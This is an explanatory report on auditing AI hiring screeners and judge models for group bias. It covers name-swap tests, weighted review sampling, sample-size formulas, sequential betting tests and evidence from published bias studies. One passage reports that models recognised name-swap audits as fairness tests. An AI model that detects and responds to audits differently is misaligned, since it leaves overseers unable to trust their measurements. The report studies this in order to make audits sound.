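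| | Judge reads group A names | Judge reads group B names |
|---|---|---|
| Screener reads group A names | 10 | 20 |
| Screener reads group B names | 20 | 40 |

Changing the name for the screener alone makes 10 more people lose their chance, and so does changing it for the judge alone. Changing it for both makes 30 more people lose their chance than changing it for neither. Testing each model separately and adding the results would give only 20, because that total leaves out the effect of the judge's bias on the extra rejections caused by the screener's bias.

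These 1,000 applications can reveal only a difference in the judge's sensitivity. The bias in case 2 is in the false flags. To find it, the employer needs a second set of applications that each lack a requirement, so that the rejections are correct.

The closest precedent is the *iterated audit* in *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2024), which tested human employers. In one experiment, the researchers put male or female names on made-up résumés and had a language model write a recommendation letter for each. Hiring managers then saw one of three combinations: a male name with a letter written for a man, a female name with the same letter, or a female name with a letter written for a woman. The experiment left out the fourth combination, a male name with a letter written for a woman.

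Managers offered 21% higher wages to men with men's letters than to women with women's letters. When the letters were the same, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. Nearly all of the disadvantage therefore arose at the first stage, through the wording of the letters.

The screener's stated reason could have the same effect as those letters. If the screener writes vague reasons for rejecting one group and precise reasons for rejecting another, the judge may treat the rejections differently even when software has removed every name. A tester could detect this by changing only the name the screener sees, as long as they also remove names and pronouns from the reason before the judge reads it.

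### Making the swap work

An audit that changes the name on a résumé also needs to change any details that conflict with it and check that the model infers the intended race and gender. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) made eight versions of each of 801 real applications for teaching jobs, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders. They changed names, titles and pronouns, replaced the applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities, and removed details that could contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband. They then asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender. In most cases, over 90% of the answers matched the intended identity. Without this check, the audit couldn't distinguish a model that ignored the name from one that failed to infer race and gender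 from it.

Models can also detect that they are being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five models sets of four applications that were identical except for the names and asked for a ranking, with ties allowed. The models tied the candidates every time. When asked separately what the request was for, they called it a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. But they also tied every set in which only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed, so the ties are not evidence of how the models treat race. A judge that reviews one rejection at a time avoids this particular problem, as long as the tester sends the versions separately.

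A test that finds no difference may be too weak to detect one. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by planting differences of known size in some of their rankings. Their method estimated a planted difference of 0.50 rank positions as 0.48. It estimated a planted difference of 0.10 as 0.08, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. An employer can run the same check on its audit, for example by deleting a random 5% of the judge's flags on group B versions and checking whether the analysis detects the change. The employer should also run the judge twice on the unchanged version to measure how much its answers vary between runs.

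Above all, the applications being compared have to match. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side experiments, new instructions seemed to bias the models against applicants with Black names, with a difference of −0.32, but those names were on weaker applications. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the difference was −0.01.

### What matching did to a hate-speech classifier

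Research on hate speech gives a larger example of the same mistake. The researchers also had to ask whether a group gets more flags because of who its members are or because of what else is in the text. Their models classify sentences rather than review hiring decisions, so this is only an analogy, and the error rates don't carry over to a judge.

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, September 2026) tested four language models on HateCheck, a public collection of 3,728 sentences that people have labelled as hateful or not. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people, compared with 3.6% or less for every other group. Someone comparing only these rates would conclude that mentioning Black people made the model much more likely to flag a sentence as hateful.

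However, HateCheck doesn't contain the same sentences for every group. Some of its harmless sentences use reclaimed slurs (insults that members of a group have adopted for themselves), but only for certain groups. These sentences accounted for 8 of the model's 13 mistakes about Black people.

Wang and Song then used only sentence templates that exist for all seven groups in the collection, so only the group's name varied. The excess for Black people, compared with the average of the other six groups, was now 3.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 7.8. With only 96 harmless templates, this excess amounts to three or four sentences. The group's name may still have some effect, but much of the original gap arose because the mix of sentences differed between groups.

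Some gaps remained after matching. Two of the models missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about other groups, by 8.3 points for Hy4 Preview and 4.4 points for DeepSeek Flash. Their stated reasons also changed with the group. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of one individual, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech. Adding a definition of hate speech that explicitly covered sex didn't clearly reduce the gap for either model.

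All four models scored above 95% on balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences, so the overall score did not reveal these gaps.

### What a name swap misses

If software removes names before the models read an application, swapping names can't change the models' output. The test would correctly find that the name has no effect, but the models could still respond to the applicant's group if other parts of the application reveal it. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the teaching applications, the differences in selection rates between groups stayed much the same.

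The way people write can be one of these other clues. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone. But *Beyond the Name* (2026), a study of résumés without names, cautions that being able to recover a person's background doesn't establish an effect on hiring decisions. An employer can test for such an effect by changing the clue, for example by rewriting a cover letter in another dialect while keeping the facts the same.

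Names are also an imprecise way to signal a protected attribute. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that a name can suggest class as well as ancestry. If the judge flags fewer rejections under a particular set of names, it may be reacting to class or to ancestry. Using many names from different social backgrounds helps to separate the two. Names don't signal disability, so a test for disability bias has to change something else, such as a mention of a support group.

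The test's largest omission is how the screener handles real differences between the groups' applications. Suppose the screener in case 1 wrongly ignores part-time payroll work, which is more common in group B. Putting a group B name on a full-time worker's résumé wouldn't add any part-time work, so the screener would treat both versions alike and pass the test, while still making twice as many mistakes in group B's real rejections. To find this fault, the employer would have to keep the name and replace two years of full-time payroll work with four years at half-time.

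## Sampling decisions for the judge and for human reviewers

Name swaps show how the models react to altered applications. To find out how often the screener is wrong about real applicants, people have to read real rejections, and they can't read all 8,000. The employer therefore has to choose two samples, one for the judge to read and one for people to re-check.

It usually makes sense for the judge to read every rejection. *Continuous Production Eval*, a guide for engineers from tianpan.co, suggests running a judge on only 1–5% of a system's traffic because judge models are expensive. That may be enough to track quality, but a judge that reads 5% of rejections gives the other 95% of rejected applicants no second chance. It would also read only about 100 of group B's 2,000 rejections. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) puts one call to a strong judge at about $0.0016 for a short text. Even if an application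 cost 20 times as much, the judge could read all 8,000 for about $250.

Human reading time is much scarcer, so the second sample needs more thought.

### Which rejections people should read

The simplest design is a *uniform* sample, in which every rejection has the same chance of selection. If people read 400 of the 8,000 rejections (about 33 hours' work), they can expect around 300 from group A and 100 from group B. Only about 28 of the 400 will have flags. A uniform sample represents the rejections fairly as a whole, but it includes few examples of anything rare.

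In a *stratified* sample, the employer divides the rejections by group, job or both, and draws a set number at random from each part, such as 200 from each group. Group B then gets twice as many readings as in the uniform sample, for the same total work.

Dividing the sample by job helps find problems confined to particular jobs. Li tested ways of monitoring an AI product for a mild drop in quality confined to one topic. A monitor that tracked each topic separately detected the drop, but one that pooled all topics never did, whether it sampled 10%, 20% or 30% of items.

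A third design, reading only the flagged rejections, misses every rejection that the judge wrongly failed to flag, however many flags are read. If the judge doesn't recognise a foreign payroll certificate, for example, the people affected never enter the review queue. Many employers will be tempted by this design because their reviewers already read the flagged cases, so it adds no cost. hamel.dev warns that sampling by a model's own flags favours problems the model can already detect, and advises keeping some random cases in every batch.

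Medical researchers call this *verification bias*. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of a scan for cancer. Of 500 patients, 100 have abnormal scans. Doctors take biopsies from 75 of those and find cancer in 50. They also take biopsies from 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find cancer in 5. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But only a tenth of the patients with normal scans had biopsies, so the scan probably missed about 50 cancers, not 5. Scaling up the abnormal group in the same way gives about 67 detected cancers, so the corrected sensitivity is 57%. If doctors had taken no biopsies from patients with normal scans, the sensitivity would have appeared to be 100%.

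Human reviewers can also search for errors where they suspect them, for example by reading the rejections of applicants with foreign certificates. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents statistical tests for this kind of search, which sometimes allowed a conclusion after as few as 20 cases. Such a search can establish that the system fails for some type of case, but it can't be used to estimate the average error rate because the reviewers chose cases where they suspected errors.

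### Weighting the sample

A practical compromise is to read every flagged rejection and a random 5% of the unflagged ones. Each unflagged one sampled then represents 20 unflagged rejections, because it had a 1 in 20 chance of selection.

Suppose the screener is at fault, as in case 1 earlier, and the reviewers make no mistakes. A typical month would look like this:

| | Rejections | People read | Found wrong | Each counts as | Estimated wrong |
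|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 560 | 560 | 410 | 1 | 410 |
| Not flagged | 7,440 | 372 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 8,000 | 932 | 415 | | 510 |

The estimated screener error rate is 510 ÷ 8,000, or 6.4%. Without the weights it would be 415 ÷ 932, or 45%, because the sample is full of rejections that the judge had flagged as doubtful. The judge's estimated sensitivity is 410 ÷ 510, or 80%. Without the weights it would be 99%.

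The same rule applies to a sample stratified by group. If people read 200 rejections from each group, each one counts as 30 rejections in group A and 10 in group B when the employer estimates the overall rate. The employer doesn't need weights to estimate the rate within one group.

The estimate depends heavily on the 5 in the second row, and reviewers might have found 2 or 9 in a different random sample of 372. The 95% interval for the number of missed errors is roughly 30 to 230, which gives a sensitivity for the judge of between 64% and 93%. Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in published medical research. One study of a self-test for cervical cancer found no missed cases and so reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but a single missed case would have lowered it to 70%.

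Splitting these results by group leaves even fewer errors to analyze. A 5% sample contains about 282 unflagged rejections from group A and 90 from group B, in which reviewers would expect to find about 3 and 2 errors, respectively. An employer that wants to compare the groups should review equal or nearly equal numbers of unflagged rejections from each.

The chance of selection can vary among unflagged rejections. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that sends people more of the cases where the human answer is hard to predict from the judge's output. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers, the method needed about 870 human labels to reach a given precision, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative. The gain may not carry over to other methods.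 Li cites a proof by Sfyraki and Wang that, for one common type of estimate, favouring uncertain cases does no better than sampling at a fixed rate once the sample is large.

Whatever the sampling rule, the employer must know each rejection's chance of being sampled, and that chance must never be zero. If reviewers skip the longest applications, weighting the rest cannot make up for the missing ones.

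### How many decisions it takes

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of cases an audit needs. With equal numbers in both groups, the number per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' true rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a test at the 5% level. The 0.84 corresponds to a *power* of 80%, meaning that the test will detect a gap of this size four times out of five.

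Detecting a difference between flag rates of 4% and 6% requires about 1,860 rejections per group (7.85 × (0.0384 + 0.0564) ÷ 0.0004). The table gives other results, where "missed errors" are wrong rejections as a share of the rejections the judge did not flag.

| Rates to tell apart | Rejections needed per group | Who reads them |
|---|---|---|
| Flags: 6% and 10% | 720 | Judge |
| Flags: 4% and 6% | 1,860 | Judge |
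| Flags: 4% and 5% | 6,740 | Judge |
| Missed errors: 1% and 2% | 2,300 | People |
| Missed errors: 1.1% and 11.2% | 85 | People |

Halving the gap from two points to one raises the number needed from 1,860 to 6,740, because the formula divides by the square of the gap.

The judge produces flag rates as part of its ordinary work. But to tell a missed-error rate of 1% from one of 2%, people would have to read 4,600 unflagged rejections, which takes about 383 hours. Half of these would come from Group B, which has only 1,800 a month, so the employer would also have to wait more than five weeks for enough cases.

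The bottom row is more encouraging. It shows case 3, where the judge shares the screener's bias and the flag rates look almost equal. The formula is only a rough guide when it predicts so few errors, but reading about 100 unflagged rejections from each group, which takes 17 hours, would probably expose a failure that large. A small random sample can therefore rule out a large failure without confirming that the judge treats the groups equally.

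### Small employers and small groups

Suppose a smaller employer rejects 400 people a month, 300 from group A and 100 from group B. To detect a difference between flag rates of 4% and 6%, it would need about 1,360 rejections from group B, which would take nearly 14 months to collect. That number is lower than 1,860 because group A supplies three times as many cases, but even with unlimited data on group A, the employer would still need about 1,100.

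With only 100 rejections from each group, the judge would have to flag about 16% of one group and 4% of the other for the employer to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A month without a significant difference is therefore almost no evidence of equal treatment. A small employer could collect data for a year, but the screener, the judge and the jobs may all change in that time. The employer might do better to run name-swap tests, which don't depend on how many real applicants each group has, or ask the vendor for results from many employers, analysed by job.

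*Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of whether repeated fairness audits give the same result, compared selection rates only for groups with at least 100 records. To compare error rates, it also required at least 30 positive and 30 negative cases per group. These minimums are low enough to leave estimates imprecise. If human reviewers find 30 wrong rejections in a group and the judge flagged 24 of them, the judge's estimated sensitivity is 80%, give or take 14 percentage points.

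Borderline pass-or-fail verdicts can also change when the same model runs with different numerical settings. In one of the study's comparisons, 17 verdicts were too close to the pass mark for the sample to settle, and 6 of them changed. None of the 43 clearer verdicts did. An employer should report the interval alongside the verdict so that readers can see whether it is borderline.

### Testing every week

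An employer with a live judge will want to check the flag rates regularly. Suppose the judge treats both groups identically and the employer runs a separate test each week at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is then 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%.

Checking more often makes this worse. Engineers commonly repeat a z-test on the most recent data every time a new result arrives. Li found that this practice raised a false alarm on 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed. Zhou and colleagues point out that someone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value is certain to see a "significant" result eventually, even if there is no difference.

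The crude remedy is to divide the 5% significance level by 52 and test each week at about the 0.1% level. That keeps the yearly chance of a false alarm below 5%, but each week's test needs more than twice as many rejections to detect the same gap.

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that stays valid however often the auditor looks at the data. The test treats the audit as a series of bets against the claim that the judge flags both groups at the same rate.

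In a simple version, the auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and takes one rejection from each group at a time, preferably for the same job. For each pair, the auditor bets a quarter of the money on group B before seeing the judge's verdicts. The money grows by 25% if the judge flags only group B's rejection, shrinks by 25% if it flags only group A's, and otherwise stays the same.

When the two flag rates are equal, wins and losses are equally likely, so the auditor can't expect to make a profit. By Ville's inequality, the chance of *ever* reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20. So the auditor can check the balance every day for years, and if they raise the alarm only at $20, the chance of a false alarm is still at most 5%.

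If the judge flags 6% of group A's rejections and 10% of group B's, it flags only group B's rejection in 9.4% of pairs and only group A's in 5.4%. After 560 pairs, a typical record would be 53 wins and 30 losses, which turns $1 into about $24. The auditor would have raised the alarm by then. Real audits usually take longer because the auditor doesn't know the best stake in advance. Chugg and colleagues' method sets the stake using earlier pairs and allows bets on either group.

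The method can also be adjusted to avoid flagging gaps too small to matter, by subtracting a tolerance from each bet, and to account for unequal chances of selection, by weighting the cases. Chugg and colleagues compared it with repeated conventional tests on credit, census and insurance data. Uncorrected tests produced far too many false alarms, and tests with increasingly strict thresholds generally took longer than this method to detect a real gap.

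No sequential test can make up for a shortage of data, though. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) used another sequential method to audit models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They allowed a gap of up to 5 percentage points between men and women. When the true gap was about 17 points, the audit reached the right answer after around 200 cases on average. When it was about 9 points, the average was around 2,400, and more than a quarter of the audits ended without an answer.

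Differences in error rates were even harder to audit. Two of the models correctly identified high earners about 8 percentage points more often for one sex than for the other. At least 70% of the audits of this gap were inconclusive, even though they could draw on more than 3,300 high earners. An employer comparing the judge's sensitivity between groups faces the same problem, because sensitivity is measured only on wrong rejections, which are rare.

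### When the flag rate changes

The employer can't tell from an alarm whether the judge or something else has changed. Providers sometimes update a model without notice, and the new version may flag more readily.

Li's solution is to have the current judge re-evaluate a fixed set of human-labelled cases, called *anchors*, at regular intervals. An employer could keep a few hundred old rejections as anchors. The applications and the human labels never change, so if the judge's verdicts on them shift by more than its usual variation, the judge has changed. If those verdicts hold steady while the flag rate on new rejections rises, the employer should look for a change in the screener or the applicants.

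Li tried this by replacing one version of Google's Gemini with another as the judge, and the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge stricter instructions instead, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs. The judge has to re-read the anchors often enough for the evidence to build up before the main alarm goes off. Otherwise the employer blames the wrong model.

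### Human review as the standard

All these estimates assume the human reviewers are right. Even a few reviewer mistakes can distort the estimates considerably, especially for unflagged rejections. Suppose reviewers wrongly overturn 1% of correct rejections. In the sample of 372, that adds about 4 false errors to the 5 real ones. Since each error in the sample counts as 20 in the estimate, the estimated number of missed errors rises from 100 to about 180.

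A second person should read every unflagged rejection that the first reviewer overturns and a random sample of those the first reviewer upholds. If the second person reads only the overturned rejections, double review can catch those that were wrongly overturned but not those that were wrongly upheld, which recreates verification bias among the employer's own staff.

The two reviewers should work independently, and the employer should measure how often they agree. The percentage of agreement can be misleading when most rejections are correct. Suppose two reviewers each overturn 10 of the same 100 rejections, but only 6 of these overlap. They agree on those 6 and on the 86 that neither overturned, or 92% of the time, but they disagree on 8 of the 14 that at least one of them overturned. Two people who each overturned 10% at random would agree 82% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much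 of the possible improvement over chance the reviewers achieved, which here is (92 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82), or 0.56.

hamel.dev recommends that most small and medium-sized companies avoid such disputes by letting one expert set the standard. That makes sense for improving a product. It is riskier in an audit for discrimination, because one person's blind spot becomes the definition of a correct decision. When several people do review the same cases, hamel.dev advises them to label separately, discuss the disagreements, clarify the rubric and then relabel the affected cases. An expert settles whatever remains. The employer should keep the original labels too, since agreement after a discussion says little about how clear the criteria were.

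Flagged and unflagged rejections also need equally careful review. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that researchers will overstate a test's sensitivity and specificity if they check its positive results with a better method than they use for its negative results. In hiring, the equivalent mistake is to study flagged applications closely and skim the rest.

The easiest way to ensure that reviewers take equal care with flagged and unflagged cases is to mix them in one queue without labels. In the example above, about 60% of the 932 cases would have flags, so reviewers couldn't safely guess the judge's verdict. The queue should also hide the applicant's name.

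### How strongly people follow a model

Hiding the model's verdict makes sense even for experienced staff, because seeing it can influence their judgment. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label the themes in excerpts from community conversations, and showed some of them a language model's suggestions. People who saw suggestions often adopted them. They were no faster than the others, but they reported more confidence in their work. When the researchers graded the model against these people's labels, it scored significantly better than against labels from people who had not seen suggestions.

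In *No Thoughts Just AI*, a University of Washington experiment, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) measured how closely people follow biased hiring recommendations. They analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 people recruited online in the United States. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unsuitable. The four all had men's names, and the résumés also signalled race through memberships of student and cultural groups.

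The participants first chose without AI advice. They then saw three sets of simulated recommendations in random order: one neutral, one moderately biased and one that recommended candidates of only one race. The moderate bias was based on how real language models had ranked such résumés. Participants who avoided the unsuitable candidate had to pick two people of one race and one of the other, so the researchers could measure how often White candidates were in the majority.

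| AI recommendations | White majority, high-status jobs | White majority, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favoured White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favoured non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

The "90%" in news reports comes from high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager, under the most extreme recommendations. The results for moderate bias are arguably more worrying, because that level of bias is more realistic and participants followed it almost exactly. In high-status jobs, the simulated AI favoured White candidates 74% of the time on average, and participants favoured them 75% of the time. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor were swayed when the AI recommended only non-White candidates for those jobs.

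Some participants took a test of unconscious associations between race and status before choosing. They were up to 13% more likely to pick candidates who went against the stereotype, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

The experiment probably overstates how often a reviewer would accept a bad flag. The four suitable candidates were so similar that participants could follow the AI without choosing a worse one, and the participants weren't professional recruiters. A reviewer who reads that an applicant has 28 months of payroll experience, when the job requires 24, has a fact to rely on. The experiment more closely resembles disputed cases, such as whether a half-time job counts in full. Reviewers who see the judge's verdict first are most likely to follow it in these cases, which are also where the employer most needs an independent opinion.

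## Evidence that judge models treat groups differently

Reviewers who see a judge's verdict first tend to adopt it, so they can also adopt the judge's biases. The closest large-scale precedent for checking a judge group by group is *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), which examined whether ChatGPT gave people different answers depending on their names. The OpenAI researchers used the company's GPT-4o model as a judge because they had 1.1 million requests to analyse, far too many for people to read.

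### How well the ChatGPT judge agreed with people

For each request, ChatGPT wrote two answers, for example one for a user with a woman's name and one for a user with a man's name. GPT-4o was shown both answers, but not which user had received which. It then judged whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or whether neither would. It judged each pair twice, once in each order.

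ChatGPT can answer the same request differently each time. It might advise Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor, and do the opposite on the next attempt. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of ordinary ones. For gender, the result was below 0.1% on a random sample of requests.

That low figure means little unless the judge can recognise a stereotype. To check this, the researchers asked crowd workers, half women and half men, the same question about 50 pairs of answers from across the range of the judge's gender ratings. They ran similar checks for three racial comparisons, using workers from both groups in each. The table shows how closely each judge's ratings correlated with the average human rating, and it includes some judges from other companies.

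| Judge | Women and men | Asian and White | Black and White | Hispanic and White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.00 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of ratings that the other accounts for. GPT-4o's ratings account for about 74% of the variation in human ratings for gender, but only 12% for the Hispanic comparison. Its ratings were therefore a poor guide to what people consider a harmful stereotype about Hispanic users, so a low measured rate of such stereotypes is weak evidence that ChatGPT treats them well. The low correlation doesn't mean that GPT-4o was hostile to Hispanic users.

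Eloundou and colleagues concluded that judges from other model families did not agree with people substantially more than GPT-4o did. Most of the table supports this, but Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.69 on the Hispanic comparison, twice GPT-4o's figure. Its gender results were almost the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, so those results alone would not have distinguished the two models. With only 50 pairs, the estimates are rough, and the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.34 runs from about 0.07 to 0.57.

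A judge model isn't always wrong when it disagrees with people. In a related test, GPT-4o judged with certainty that one list of software tools used more technical terminology than another, while crowd workers slightly favored the other list. The researchers suggest that experts might have agreed with GPT-4o, because the tools on the list it chose have more advanced features.

An early version of the judge failed in a different way. When the researchers told GPT-4o which answer had gone to which group, it called nearly any difference a harmful stereotype, even trivial ones. When they swapped the groups, it often called the same pair of answers a harmful stereotype again, contradicting its first verdict. Hiding the groups reduced the problem. A hiring judge that knows an applicant's race and is told to look for discrimination might similarly flag too many rejections.

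An employer should therefore measure the judge's sensitivity and false-flag rate separately for each group, with enough labelled cases from each.

### What happens when the candidate's group changes

Most of the other evidence comes from tests of screeners. In a field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, which Eloundou and colleagues cite, human employers responded to applications with White-sounding names 50% more often than to those with distinctly Black names. Several tests of models found the opposite pattern, although models trained on human writing might be expected to copy the employers' bias.

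In their 2024 test with real teaching applications, Gaebler and colleagues had eight models rate every version of each application from 1 to 5. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones. The racial differences were smaller in the two Mistral models. The researchers then varied the test for one model, GPT-3.5. The pattern persisted when they reworded the instructions, left out the interviews, told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines, or moved the job from a diverse Texas school district to a mostly White one in West Virginia.

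Castleman and colleagues gave nine models pairs of equally qualified candidates. When the models had to choose, they picked White men least often overall. But GPT-5 showed negligible differences between groups, and the pattern weakened or reversed for a sales job that required German.

The models could also decline to choose, which was the right answer for equally qualified candidates. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined in about 99% of the pairs for software engineering jobs, but Llama 3.1 8B did so in only 18%. When the résumés stated the candidate's group, for example through an award from a Black professional association, the models wrongly preferred White men in 14% of cases and candidates from the other groups in 24% on average. But when one candidate was better qualified, they mistakenly favoured each group at similar rates, so a candidate's group seems to have mattered mainly when the candidates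 were equally qualified.

*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, tested 20 models on a wider range of decisions. In 12 scenarios, the models chose between a man and a woman for something desirable, such as a promotion or a mortgage. Each pair of documents appeared twice, with the man's and the woman's details swapped. The models chose the woman in 56.4% of about 24,000 decisions. In another 12 scenarios, the outcome was undesirable, such as a layoff or an eviction, and the models chose the woman 48.7% of the time. Differences between ethnic groups were tiny in the first set and not significant for any model in the second.

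This contrast matters for a judge because an employer can ask it about either a benefit ("Should this applicant get a second look?") or a harm ("Does this applicant deserve to be rejected?"). Rozado didn't test wordings like these, but an employer could ask its judge both questions about the same rejections and compare the flag rates.

### Small averages and what they hide

Two studies from 2026 found that names had little or no effect on average when a model scored candidates one at a time. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, used data from their employer, Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers. They ran a *factorial experiment*, which tests every combination of the characteristics under study, so that they could separate the effect of each one.

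Researchers created 10,800 profiles of software developers and paired each with 16 projects. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then scored each of the 172,800 combinations out of 10. The table shows the average change in score when one characteristic of a strong candidate was changed.

| Change to the profile | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Too little experience | −2.25 |
| No track record on the platform | −1.2 |
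| Very different technical skills | −0.7 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| European woman's name instead of a European man's | +0.002 |
| Arabic man's name instead of a European man's | +0.001 |

The effects of the names were not statistically significant, but the model weighed some qualifications differently depending on the name. An Arabic name lowered a perfect candidate's score by 0.026 points. The penalty for lacking experience was 0.071 points smaller for candidates with Arabic names, so having such a name raised an inexperienced candidate's score by 0.045 points. The penalty for lacking a track record was 0.068 points larger, so an Arabic name lowered the score of a candidate without a track record by 0.094 points. These effects largely cancel out in the average.

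These differences are very small and would change a decision only for an applicant close to the cut-off. But they show why a name-swap test of a judge needs applications with different strengths and weaknesses. A test that used only perfect candidates would have found a slight disadvantage for Arabic names and missed the advantage for inexperienced applicants.

Roy and colleagues tested whether four models treated Indian surnames associated with constitutionally protected castes and tribes differently from other Indian surnames. They found no statistically significant difference in scores or shortlisting. They also tested first names associated with White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian Americans. Three models showed no significant differences, but the fourth, Nemotron-3-Ultra, showed 29 significant differences between groups defined by ethnicity and sex. It gave one surgeon's résumé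 a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names.

Roy and colleagues summarise their results as "little or no bias", which is fair for three of the models but not for Nemotron. Individual scores could also differ sharply between surnames without any overall pattern. GPT-OSS-120B gave a résumé missing two qualifications 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. Nadar is the surname in the protected category. In another case, Nemotron gave the protected surname 78 and the other one 55.

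### Why the results disagree

Models can favor different groups even when everything else stays the same. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can rank résumés by their similarity to a job advertisement. With a model from the company Cohere, White women were the most common group in the top 10% of résumés 48% of the time, and Black men were 4% of the time. With one from Mistral, White men were the most common group 73% of the time, and White women were 5% of the time. An employer therefore can't assume that its own judge favors the same groups as a model tested in a study.

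Measured bias also depends on whether the model compares candidates or scores them separately. Suppose a model gives women 0.1 points more than equally good men on a 100-point scale. If it must choose between a man and a woman who are equally good, it picks the woman every time. If it scores each candidate alone against a cut-off of 70, the same preference changes the result only for candidates within 0.1 points of the cut-off. This may be why Rozado found a clear preference and Hoffmann and colleagues found almost none. When Hoffmann and colleagues had their model rank profiles side by side, it relied more on candidates' demographic characteristics. The study by Bamgbelu and colleagues described earlier showed the same contrast between ranking and separate scores.

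A judge needs more careful testing if it compares rejected applicants with successful ones, as it must when only the best 50 go through, because that task is closer to the forced choice. Checking one rejection against narrow questions is closer to the test with separate scores.

Researchers also signal group membership in different ways. Rozado gave each candidate a gendered name and a field stating their gender. Hoffmann and colleagues used only first names and included no Arabic women's names, because few women with such names offer software development on the platform. Seshadri and colleagues varied the first name but gave everyone the surname Williams. In Castleman and colleagues' study, models were generally worse at treating equal candidates as equal when awards and memberships identified their group than when only names suggested it.

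Some apparent bias is general instability. In Seshadri and colleagues' tests, changing the first name to one from another group pushed an average of 46% of the top five résumés out of the top five. But changes unrelated to the candidate's group, such as ten typing errors, missing line breaks or another name from the same group, sometimes disturbed the rankings about as much. Unlike bias, which consistently favours one group, instability moves results in both directions, as with Roy and colleagues' surnames. An employer should therefore also swap names within each group and treat only changes beyond that baseline as bias.

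Rozado's 48.7% for women in the unfavourable scenarios was statistically significant only because the sample was large, at about 24,000 decisions.

All these studies tested screeners, so they are only indirect evidence about judges. A judge reads the same kind of application and is often the same kind of model, so it could react to the same names. A screener that favours women rejects fewer of them, whereas a judge that favours women flags more of their rejections, so rejected men get fewer second chances. The judge also sees the screener's decision and reason, and a good rubric requires it to quote evidence. This should leave less room for preference than asking which candidate is better, although none of these studies measured how much less.

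### Preferences that mention no group

A judge can treat groups differently without reacting to group membership at all. Suppose a judge catches 90% of wrong rejections when the application is neatly formatted and 60% when it is plain text, whoever the applicant is. If 80% of group A's applications are neatly formatted and 40% of group B's are, the judge's sensitivity is

0.80 × 90% + 0.20 × 60% = 84% for group A, and

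0.40 × 90% + 0.60 × 60% = 72% for group B.

The 12-point gap is the 30-point difference in how well the judge handles the two formats multiplied by the 40-point difference in how often the groups use them. If either difference were zero, there would be no gap. A name-swap test would not detect the gap, because the name does not affect the judge's output.

Many judges do have preferences of this kind. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 judges for 12 biases, using a benchmark they created called JudgeBiasBench. The test starts with pairs of chatbot answers that people have compared, so the better answer is known. For most of the style biases, another model adds a feature such as confident wording to the worse answer and removes it from the better one. The researchers then count how many of the judge's correct choices become wrong.

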